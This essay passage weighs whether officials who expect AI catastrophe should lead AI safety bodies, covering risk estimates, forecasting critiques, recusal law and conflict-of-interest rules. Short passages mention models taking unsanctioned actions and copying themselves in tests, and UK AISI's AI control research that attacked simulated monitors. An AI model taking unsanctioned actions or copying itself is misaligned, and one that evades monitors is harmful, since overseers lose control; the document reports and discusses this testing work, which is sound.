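| Harm of the catastrophe compared with the cost of delay | Share of the risk that delay removes | Delay is worth it if the probability is above |
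|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times as large | One tenth | 0.1% |
| 1,000 times as large | One tenth | 1% |
| 1,000 times as large | One hundredth | 10% |

In the top row, a candidate with an estimate of 1% and a candidate with an estimate of 20% should both want the delay, while in the bottom row only the 20% candidate should. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it often gives no reason to choose the candidate with the higher estimate, since a sensible official with a low estimate can do the same calculation. Where the two candidates disagree, the higher estimate leads to the better decision only if it is closer to the truth. The table also shows that the decision depends heavily on whether the delay would work, and a person with a high estimate of the danger can have poor judgement about remedies.

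The serious objection is that false alarms also do harm. They delay AI's benefits, and a patient who dies waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find suffers an irreversible loss. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models give some idea of the harm caution can do. They lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, and Lutnick lifted them saying that the company had dealt with the government's safety concerns. So the alarm may not have been false, but the controls hurt Anthropic's customers either way.

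Irving said he would be "totally lying" if he denied that a slowdown involves a trade-off, since stronger models can do more things, better and probably more cheaply. He would accept the trade-off because he thinks people have barely learned to use existing models and would keep finding valuable uses for them even if companies stopped training new ones for ten years. When the interviewer pointed out that growth statistics don't yet show this, Irving cited the wide use of AI for programming and his own experience with the models, which is fairly weak evidence for such a large economic claim.

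Critics also fear losing ground to rivals. NDTV reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performs competitively with some of the world's leading systems, so an American delay might simply let a rival get ahead. Irving accepts that a slowdown wouldn't affect every company equally. He thinks that fewer than ten people, including company heads, national leaders and possibly some people in China, could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed. He says less about what the others should do if one of them refuses.

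False alarms also damage an official's credibility, and this is the harm that should worry supporters most. If an official warns of disaster three times and nothing happens, ministers may ignore a fourth warning that turns out to be right. False alarms can therefore contribute to a missed catastrophe, which the argument treats as the worse mistake. The best reply is that officials can start with small, reversible precautions, such as another week of tests or a private warning to the developer, and save public warnings for strong evidence. But a good official would do that whatever their estimate. The asymmetry between the two mistakes still justifies some extra caution, but a government can write that caution into the job's duties without asking candidates for their estimates.

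### Symmetry

Supporters also argue that low estimates are predictions too. The PrivacyTools list puts the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Richard Sutton at 0%, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, at less than 0.01%. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chances at 99% or more, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The same article notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. If that is a reason to discount a 20% estimate, it is also a reason to discount LeCun's. A government that rejected everyone with a high estimate and never asked the other candidates for theirs would in effect be favoring low forecasts, even if it claimed not to be relying on forecasts at all.

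A near-zero estimate can do practical harm in a testing job. Suppose a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if a danger is real as if it isn't. By the ordinary rules of probability, someone who began at 1% should now be at about 9%, and someone who began at 20% should be at about 71%. Someone who began at exactly 0% or 100% would not move, whatever the evidence. People who say "zero" usually mean "too small to bother with", but even that is an awkward view for someone who decides which dangers to test for.

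The standard reply is that whoever makes an extraordinary claim bears the burden of proof. No technology has ever wiped out humanity or taken control from it, so on this view people who predict that AI will do so have to show why this time is different. Their opponents can rely on the record and treat "it won't happen" as the default, just as nobody has to prove that there is no teapot in orbit around the sun.

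This reply has some force, but it depends on which claim seems extraordinary. Many people with high estimates would say the extraordinary claim is that companies can build systems cleverer than any human and keep them under control at the first attempt. The burden of proof also varies with the purpose. In a criminal court it lies on the prosecutor, but a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. And the claim that catastrophe is unlikely but can't be ruled out needs much less evidence than a claim to be sure of the answer. Although the historical record is a good reason to start with a low estimate, it is a poor reason to be certain that there will be no catastrophe.

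The symmetry argument supports only the weak claim, though. If nobody can check these forecasts, a government shouldn't exclude people for a high one, but it shouldn't treat a high one as a credential either. Supporters who use this argument therefore can't easily go on to make the strong claim.

### Preparation

The last argument is that someone has to start preparing for a catastrophic danger while it is still in doubt, because tests, trained staff and agreed procedures take years to build. A government that waits for proof may not get it until the catastrophe happens. Irving calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in 2026. He thinks a wise government would work on both the AI risks that are already here and those that may never arrive.

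Several people publicly made versions of this argument in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025, the press reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 NIST employees, mostly recent hires, which would have gutted the US institute. Meyer reports that Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, said the cuts would take away the "eyes and ears" the country needed to see when AI was likely to trigger nuclear or biological risks. He added that the savings would be trivial.

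Budd, a Republican, wrote his letter in June 2026 after reports that the institute had received orders to stop publishing its findings. He asked the White House to let it keep testing and, as far as possible, publishing, because the ability to evaluate the most advanced AI would "only become more critical". The same month, OpenAI proposed that the institute become the government's lead body for AI safety and, once it had the capacity, require tests of the most capable models before release. Anthropic went further and asked Congress for mandatory tests for catastrophic risks, with binding powers to block dangerous AI, according to the newsletter of Carta (2026), a financial software company. Both companies had a commercial interest in the details, since a large developer can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one.

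Critics can use the same examples to argue that preparation doesn't require officials with high estimates. Budd argued for a strong testing body by citing American competitiveness and the security flaws in Chinese models, and he didn't mention extinction or takeover. Supporters answer that Budd's reasons cover dangers people can already see. They say that somebody also has to prepare for risks beyond the "demonstrable" ones that the US institute now concentrates on, and that an official who thinks those further risks are fantasies will probably spend the money elsewhere.

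This is the best argument for the strong claim, but it supports only a modest version of it. An official needs to think the danger likely enough to be worth preparing for, and someone with an estimate of 2% or 3% could easily think that. The argument gives a government a reason not to appoint people whose estimate is zero to this kind of work, but not much reason to prefer someone at 40% to someone at 4%.

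It also needs a limit, because no government can prepare for every disaster people can imagine. One sensible test is whether the preparation would be useful even if the worst never happened. UK AISI's research on "AI control", or ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, passes that test fairly well. When the work began, no developer had such defences, so the researchers simulated them and attacked the simulations. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both started using monitors of this kind. Irving welcomes the change but doesn't claim that his institute caused it. Still, when the companies installed real defences, the British government already had people who knew how to attack them.

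## The case against appointing them

Preparing for one danger takes money and staff away from others, so somebody has to decide which dangers come first. Critics of these appointments don't want people who expect a catastrophe to make that decision. Few of them object to government testing itself; they mostly dispute who should run the tests and what the tests should look for. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the fear of runaway machines as a science-fiction trope, but calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that AI agents act on motives of their own, but accepts that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with them.

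### Numbers without a method

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who advise policymakers on AI, argue against relying on catastrophe estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They reason that because people can't ignore laws, a state that limits their freedom owes them a reason, which shouldn't be a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If the reason is a probability, somebody has to be able to defend it to a sceptic. They know of three ways to do that and argue that none works for AI catastrophe.

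One way to estimate the probability of an event is induction, which means counting similar past cases, as an insurer does. Choosing the group of similar cases, or reference class, always takes some judgement. When Greece looked likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever left, but a forecaster could still compare it with past failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster would need to know.

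Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory of how the event would happen. Asteroid impacts are one of the few extinction risks for which this works. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and how governments will respond to them. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it needs as much as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that assumption is far less certain than anything in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on loss of control even if it holds.

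The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, where the forecaster can't show a method and asks to be trusted because of a good record. But people who had studied AI risk for months still gave answers that differed by a factor of 100 or more, and we can't tell which of them to believe from their success in forecasting other subjects, such as elections.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring barely detects a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. Two hypothetical forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The first is better, but their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. If they forecast separate sets of events, it would take roughly a hundred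 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Both are common ways of grading forecasts.

Those numbers are large in large part because of how the comparison is set up. If both people forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation suggests that about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand might be enough. So Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "empirically undetectable" is too strong. But even a forecaster with a superb record on rare floods and bank failures would have to show that the skill carries over to AI, which raises the reference-class problem again.

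Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of the risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score, which is used to grade forecasts, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons why estimates might be too low less persuasive, and they leave them aside because the people asking for restrictions carry the burden of proof. That is defensible in a debate about laws, but a government choosing between a candidate who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 20% needs to know whether estimates might be too low as well as too high.

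The philosopher Huw Price had answered part of this argument two months before they published it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) points out that risk managers routinely work with rough, disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. They have no alternative when they must choose, and doing nothing is also a choice. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither group had many past flights on which to base its figure. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers' rough figure was close.

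The comparison is generous to AI forecasters, since the *Challenger* engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted. Price concedes that AI experts are less closely connected to the danger they warn about.

Price and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most directly about small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any restriction. Price knows the problem but thinks it doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would be unlikely to accept that answer, because they distrust those claims.

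A reader made a simpler objection in the comments under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If nobody can forecast this risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and it seems fair to ask, as the reader did, whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

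*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, adds that delaying while experts disagree carries its own risks. This reply still relies on some judgment of probability. LawAI, a legal research group, lists among the proposal's assumptions "a real possibility" of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years. But that is a much weaker claim than Christiano's 22%, and people who would never agree on a number may well accept it.

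Narayanan and Kapoor haven't withdrawn the argument. They still list the 2024 essay as foundational in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays. Since then they have written more about what governments should do instead. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper predicting that AI will transform society over decades, gives no probabilities and recommends resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan also sounds less dismissive of research into threats to humanity's existence than the 2024 essay might suggest. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he counted these threats among the "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were studying them.

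They came closest to the question of appointments in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They accept that governments may sometimes act before a harm has occurred, but they demand stronger reasons for doing so, especially when the restriction falls on people who didn't cause the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They rate voluntary tests before release as a mild measure that could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. The US institute does roughly that kind of work. Their argument therefore counts against an official who would ban a model because of a 20% estimate, but hardly at all against one who tests models and reports the results.

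### Harms that already exist

In April 2024 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the technology site Ars Technica that the underlying problem behind Christiano's appointment was that Biden's executive order had directed NIST to worry about fantasy scenarios. She thought NIST could have taken the work in another direction. Since she blamed the policy, she would presumably have objected to anyone hired to carry it out.

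Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, attacked the ideas behind the policy. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper from the same month, she and the philosopher Émile Torres linked the ambition to build all-purpose AI to a group of movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism, and traced those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while the language of "safety" helps the builders escape accountability. They urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop proper safety procedures for them. An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true, so the link to eugenics does little to show that loss of control won't happen. The point about defined tasks is stronger, and many people with high estimates of the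 risk would agree with it.

Critics of this kind want more attention for biased decisions, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. Bender also objects to who gets treated as an expert. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an article on the alarm after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, relays her view that journalists are too credulous towards people in the industry, whether enthusiastic or frightened, and ignore the critics or label them sceptics. If she is right, appointing a frightened insider to lead a safety body would give that imbalance official backing.

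The complaint includes a testable prediction that people worry less about present harms when they hear more about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the topics would differ but the tone would not. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

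The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the existential-risk headlines, compared with the control group. "Unclear" marks results that were not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
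| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, unclear (May) | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant (May) | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe. Only the −0.42 in the last row looks like a distraction effect, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In every group, people also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is decent evidence that reading about doom doesn't distract people from present harms, at least in the minutes after they read five headlines. It can't rule out a slower effect from years of such coverage.

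Some people have read more into the experiments. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites them as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but in the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution matters for government, because a survey respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but an agency with $10 million a year has to choose how to divide it. If it hires an engineer to test whether models can copy themselves, it can't spend the same salary on someone to audit hiring software for bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators'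 attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at public and political debate and finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. But steady attention doesn't show that funding has held steady too. A breakdown of a safety body's spending by type of risk, before and after an alarmed official arrived, would settle the matter.

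Even a shift in spending might have another cause. The US institute's current examples of risks to test for include neither discrimination nor loss of control, so critics like Bender and people like Christiano could both complain that the government has left out their main concern.

### NIST's reputation for measurement

NIST can't order companies to adopt most of its standards. Companies use them because they trust the agency's measurements, which makes its reputation unusually valuable. NIST's website, as quoted by VentureBeat, lists "rigorous traceability" among the agency's core competencies. A traceable measurement links back, through a documented series of calibrations, to an agreed reference such as the kilogram. There is no such reference for the danger of losing control of AI. If NIST published a shaky result on that subject, people might also trust its work on encryption or medical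 tests less.

Divyansh Kaushik wanted the institute's work to build on NIST's strengths, not "remake" the agency's mission, and he wanted the best measurement scientists to do it. That is why the reported threats of resignation worried him so much. An AI expert can't easily replace a scientist who has spent twenty years learning how measurements go wrong.

But he would have held any candidate to that. The unfamiliar task came from the president's order, and any head of AI safety would have had to invent tests for it. When the department announced the appointments, NIST's director said the new team would help establish the measurement science for safe AI, according to NIST. She could hardly have said otherwise, but the claim has some merit. A laboratory can't measure the probability of an AI takeover, but it can check whether a model copies itself to another computer when given the chance,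 and a second laboratory can repeat the test. An institute that publishes such results without estimating the probability of catastrophe is doing work close to what NIST usually does.

The loss of scientists that Kaushik feared never visibly happened. The institute's reported decision to stop publishing its research is probably a bigger threat to its standing, because outsiders can't check unpublished measurements.

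### A small network

In March 2024, a week after the report of the revolt at NIST, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described Christiano as part of a "wide web" of people linked to effective altruism who were influencing American policy.

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI catastrophe backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given the RAND Corporation $25 million. RAND had advised on Biden's executive order, and the article says that effective altruists held senior posts there, including that of chief executive. The Commerce Department set up the US institute to carry out its duties under that order, and RAND was then a possible recipient of a grant connected with the institute. It is reasonable to ask whether a donor's priorities became the government's through a think tank that looked neutral. The payments and jobs don't show that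 this happened, since a donor may fund work that a think tank already wanted to do, and advising on an order is very different from writing it. An editor's note under the article records a correction about RAND's part in drafting the order.

Other parts of the article rely on guilt by association. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a State Department-funded report on AI risk, said he was not an effective altruist. The article cites his years on the web forum LessWrong and a past collaboration with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for predicting doom, as evidence that he shares many of the movement's views, though it acknowledges that the nature of the collaboration is unclear. It mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who funded effective altruism, without connecting him to anyone at the institute. It includes Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade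 Commission, because she had estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe, but identifies no tie between her and the movement. It also misreads Christiano's "50-50" remark as a 50% chance of human extinction.

A better version of the objection concerns shared mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work led by their Princeton colleague Shazeda Ahmed, which describes a community where research and social life are closely intertwined and where forecasting has become central to how people form beliefs, whereas scientists more widely rely on peer review. If an institute's head, staff and outside testers all learned the subject in that community, they may overlook the same error, even if everyone is honest and no money changes hands.

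Supporters can answer that the field is small, so most people able to run these tests will know one another. That explains the overlap but doesn't remove the risk of a shared error, so reviewers from outside the community are still needed. Because people whose interests suffer from a warning often attack the character and motives of whoever gives it, Price suggests that decision-makers ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. By that test, a government should closely examine a candidate's funders and choice of reviewers but disregard which web forums the candidate reads.

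### The incentive to find danger

The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that heads of government bureaus tend to seek larger budgets, because pay, prestige and influence usually come with them. The head of a safety body could do this by reporting frightening results, which are a good reason to give the body more money and power. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar danger for government as a whole. They expect demands for new powers to keep growing as AI improves, unless the people making them can say where they would stop. They note that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance, but that courts and later administrations rolled back US controls on encryption software.

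Any ambitious official has this incentive, but critics worry more about one who expects a catastrophe, because that belief pushes the official in the same direction. A tester who finds nothing dangerous can always suspect that a cleverer prompt would have succeeded and try again, but has less reason to keep looking for an innocent explanation after finding something alarming. Each habit can be good practice, but together they could bias the results of a tester who expects bad news, even an honest one.

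The official also chooses how to present a result. UK AISI could truthfully have summed up its July 2026 cybersecurity tests as 19 unsanctioned actions in four days, or as 112 clean tests out of 122.

The reply is that officials can also gain from finding nothing. A head of testing who hopes for a job at an AI company, or who serves ministers eager for investment, has reason to keep bad news quiet. Raising alarm doesn't reliably bring in more funding, either. Congress initially gave the US institute up to $10 million in March 2024, and its annual budget was still about $10 million in 2026, after Christiano had spent two years as head of safety. An incentive is a reason to check someone's work, but it doesn't show that anyone gave in to it. Showing that requires comparing the body's findings with those of other testers.

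### Objections that don't need an estimate

Lina Khan stated her estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe while she was running the Federal Trade Commission, and Narayanan and Kapoor recall that she offered it as a sign of optimism. As far as anyone knows, Collin Burns had not stated an estimate when he lost his post.

Only the argument about speculation is directly about an official's estimate of the risk, and it matters most when the official uses that estimate to justify a restriction. Even then, an official who privately put the risk at 20% could impose the same restriction and avoid the criticism by never disclosing the estimate.

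The other objections would all apply to a candidate who had never stated a probability of catastrophe. Bender's objection is about priorities, and Ian Hogarth's taskforce drew the same complaint although he had published no estimate. Kaushik's is about the agency's methods and its scientists. A badly chosen head could drive those scientists out, whatever he or she thought about extinction. Funding ties and a narrow circle of colleagues can compromise even someone who puts the risk at zero. Any head of the agency has a budgetary incentive to find danger, though a high estimate may strengthen it by adding a sincere reason to look.

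## The case for judging the post and its rules, not the estimate

If most of the objections to a frightened official would apply to anyone else in the job, a government could stop asking about estimates and look instead at what the post allows its holder to do and who can check or overrule them. On this third view, the estimate of someone who heads a testing laboratory hardly matters, so long as they can't block a product and other laboratories can repeat the tests. It matters much more if an official can order a company to withdraw a model, and the remedy in that case is to limit the official's power.

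American administrative law already works roughly like this. For decades, companies have asked courts to remove outspoken regulators. Whether judges treat a strong opinion as prejudgment, meaning that the official has decided a matter before hearing it, depends on the official's task.

### Two tests for a closed mind

Officials who decide individual cases face the stricter test, which comes from a dispute over a charm school. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had accused Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools of false advertising, including a claim that its courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint, and the FTC's lawyers appealed to the commissioners. While the appeal was pending, FTC chairman Paul Rand Dixon gave a speech criticizing newspapers for running advertisements about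 "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". Six months later the commissioners, including Dixon, ruled against the school.

In 1970 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the ruling because Dixon had taken part. Under its test, which doesn't require proof of actual bias, an official can't judge a case if a neutral observer might conclude that he "has in some measure adjudged the facts" before the hearing.

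Officials who write general rules get far more freedom. In November 1977, FTC chairman Michael Pertschuk argued in a speech that advertisers exploit children's inexperience and that sugary foods may harm them. Five months later, the FTC proposed restrictions on television advertising to children. Trade associations asked Pertschuk to step aside, but he refused, saying he held only "tentative views on policy issues or legislative facts", according to *Decisional Officials' Participation in Rulemaking Proceedings* (1980), a document from ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies work. A trial judge applied the Cinderella test and barred him from the proceeding.

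The D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed that order in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). It held that a court may remove a rule-writer only on a "clear and convincing showing" of "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. Pertschuk had made assumptions about children in general, and he remained free to drop them after hearing from the industry.

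The court based its reasoning on the distinction between adjudicative and legislative facts. Adjudicative facts concern what particular parties did, when and with what intent. A hearing is a good way to establish them, but not if the person deciding has already made up their mind. Legislative facts are general and include predictions and judgements about risk, which no witness can settle. An agency also has to believe that something may be wrong before it proposes a rule. Judge Harold Leventhal, who agreed with the result, thought it would be "the height of absurdity" to start the process without such a concern.

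A general opinion doesn't automatically disqualify someone from judging a case, either. In 1948 the Supreme Court let FTC commissioners decide whether cement makers' pricing broke the law, although the commissioners had already told Congress and the president that the practice amounted to illegal price-fixing. The Court found that their earlier statements didn't show that their minds were "irrevocably closed". So a regulator who dislikes a type of conduct is in a very different position from Dixon, who had all but described the school whose case he was judging.

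These limits are weak, and lawful participation can still go badly. Pertschuk won in court, but in 1980 Congress barred the FTC from restricting the advertisements as unfair, and the agency abandoned the proposal the following year.

### Lina Khan and Meta

The most prominent recent attempt to use these rules was against Lina Khan when she ran the FTC. Companies wanted her off their cases because of her views on their market power, not her estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

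Facebook first asked her in July 2021 to step aside from the FTC's decision to sue it. Prosecutors are supposed to have a view, and the court hearing the lawsuit found that none of her statements required her to withdraw "from her service as prosecutor". Revolving Door Project's *Letter To IG Katsaros on DAEO Pankey* (2023), a complaint from a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, quotes this finding from an internal memo.

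The second request was harder to dismiss. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, wanted to buy Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software. The FTC challenged the purchase before its in-house tribunal, and Khan would have helped decide the case. According to the FTC order on the request, Meta's evidence included a press release from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group Khan had worked for. The release was about an article urging the FTC to ban Facebook from buying other companies for at least five years.

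Khan (2022) replied that she could properly vote to issue a complaint because doing so is an act of accusation. Her Democratic colleagues went further and relied on the cement case to let her stay on as a judge (*When Should Bias Be Grounds for Recusal?*, 2024). Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, argued in a dissent published by the FTC that letting Khan judge the case would violate due process and federal ethics standards. Reason (2023) reported that Wilson later resigned, partly over the decision, and scoffed at the idea of Khan sitting "as a purportedly impartial judge".

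Meta had a fair point. If Khan shared her old employer's call to stop one named company from buying others, that is closer to Dixon's speech than to Pertschuk's. But the Within deal didn't exist when the employer issued its press release, so she can't have weighed the deal's facts. No court settled the matter. A federal judge refused to block the purchase in early 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the FTC soon dropped its case.

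### A regulator at 30%

Suppose Congress creates an AI regulator and the president appoints Martha to lead it. Martha is a researcher who has published an estimate of a 30% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. Her two jobs are to write a rule on how companies must test frontier models and to decide whether Company A may release its new model.

The first job raises little legal difficulty. Her 30% estimate is a prediction about a whole technology, which makes it a very clear example of a legislative fact. It also leaves a 70% chance that the catastrophe won't happen, so it is poor evidence of a closed mind. A company would need much stronger evidence, such as an email in which she said she would issue the rule whatever anyone submitted.

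The release decision is harder, because American law treats licensing as deciding a case. But her estimate has very little to do with Company A. Suppose she expects companies to release 300 frontier models by 2050 and spreads her 30% evenly across them. She then gives each release about a 1 in 850 chance of causing the catastrophe. Someone with a 1% estimate who did the same would give each about a 1 in 30,000 chance. An even spread is unrealistic, since most worried people expect later models to carry more of the risk, but the example shows that someone can have a high estimate for AI as a whole without having already judged a particular model.

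The table gives the likely results if Company A asks a court to remove her. No court has applied either test to an AI regulator, so these results are based on interpretations of older cases.

| What Martha said beforehand | Can she write the testing rule? | Can she decide on Company A's model? |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a 30% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050." | Yes | Very probably |
| "No company should release a model without testing for loss of control." | Yes | Probably, as with the cement commissioners |
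| "Company A's new model is too dangerous to release." | Probably | No |
| "Nothing anyone submits will change my mind on this." | No, if she meant the rule | No, if she meant the model |

The strict test suits disputes about the past, such as what a charm school promised its students. Whether a model is safe to release is partly a prediction, and the D.C. Circuit gave rule-writers more freedom mainly because they have to make predictions. A court could therefore be more lenient with Martha than with Dixon. Company A would answer that predictions are where her fears could decide the outcome.

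That answer shows a limit of these tests, which address what an official has said about a case but not how the official weighs ambiguous evidence. They also favor officials who keep their views to themselves, as a hiring rule based on stated estimates would. And they apply only where the official has legal power to use, so neither would have applied to Christiano's work, and no such rule covers private advice to a minister, however influential.

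### Money is easier to regulate than belief

The law is much stricter about financial interests. A federal criminal statute forbids officials to work on a matter that would affect their own finances, their spouse's, or those of an organisation they serve as a director. Under separate ethics rules, officials should stay out of matters involving a company they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency approves. Forecasts don't count as interests under either rule. Officials may also step aside simply because taking part would look bad, but this requirement is softer.

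The Khan dispute illustrates the difference. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023) reports that Lorielle Pankey, the FTC's ethics official, advised Khan to withdraw from the Meta case to avoid an appearance of bias, but left the choice to her and found that taking part wouldn't violate the ethics rules. It then emerged that Pankey owned Meta stock. The Revolving Door Project, which firmly supported Khan, complained that Khan had only voiced an opinion as a private individual, whereas Pankey had money at stake. Pankey's shares don't make her advice wrong, but she could have removed her conflict of interest by selling them, and Khan had no similar way to give up her opinion of Facebook.

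Ian Hogarth came to the British taskforce with both a belief, expressed in his essay, and a financial interest, his stakes in AI start-ups. The usual remedies for a financial interest are to sell it or to stay out of decisions that affect it. His belief and his interest also conflicted, since the kind of slowdown he had called for would presumably have hurt some of the companies he had backed.

Under ordinary rules, Collin Burns's recent job at Anthropic would have kept him out of decisions about the company for up to a year unless the Commerce Department approved, a serious handicap for the director of a body that tests Anthropic's models. Any shares he still held would have been a bigger problem. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so an early employee's stake could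 be worth many times a government salary. The same rules might explain why nobody raised his time at OpenAI, if he had left more than a year before. But he could have dealt with all of these conflicts and kept the job by selling his shares, waiting or letting a deputy decide.

The statute could also apply to Christiano. If his advisory role makes him a government employee, his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board counts as an interest in matters that affect the foundation, whatever he thinks about AI takeover.

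Conflict-of-interest rules deal with financial bias but not with the bias that comes from belief, which can distort judgement at least as much and is harder to remove. Someone who has spent ten years warning of a disaster has a reputation that depends on it, and they can't sell that reputation as they could sell shares. This is a fair objection to the approach, but I doubt a rule against beliefs could do better. Everyone qualified to run a safety body has some opinion about AI, so the rule would disqualify either everybody or only the people whose opinions the government disliked.

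### Procedures that dilute one person's view

Governments can't remove an official's beliefs, but they can limit how much those beliefs affect the work. The International AI Safety Report is a good example. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his part in developing modern AI and is well known for worrying about its risks. In 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. The first full edition of the report, published in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. It made no policy recommendations. Readers couldn't have worked out Bengio's estimate from its passage on loss of control, which recorded that some experts thought it implausible, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so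 great.

The chair still has final responsibility for the text and considerable influence over who drafts it. The larger problem is that a literature review can report three opinions without choosing between them, while an official has to approve or reject an application.

A board of people with mixed views can put a disagreement to a vote. The FTC is meant to have five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. Wilson's dissent gave the public a detailed argument against Khan's role, but it didn't change the result. A president can also make a board less mixed, as Trump did in March 2025 when he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Boards can be slow as well, which is a serious drawback if a model is already doing damage.

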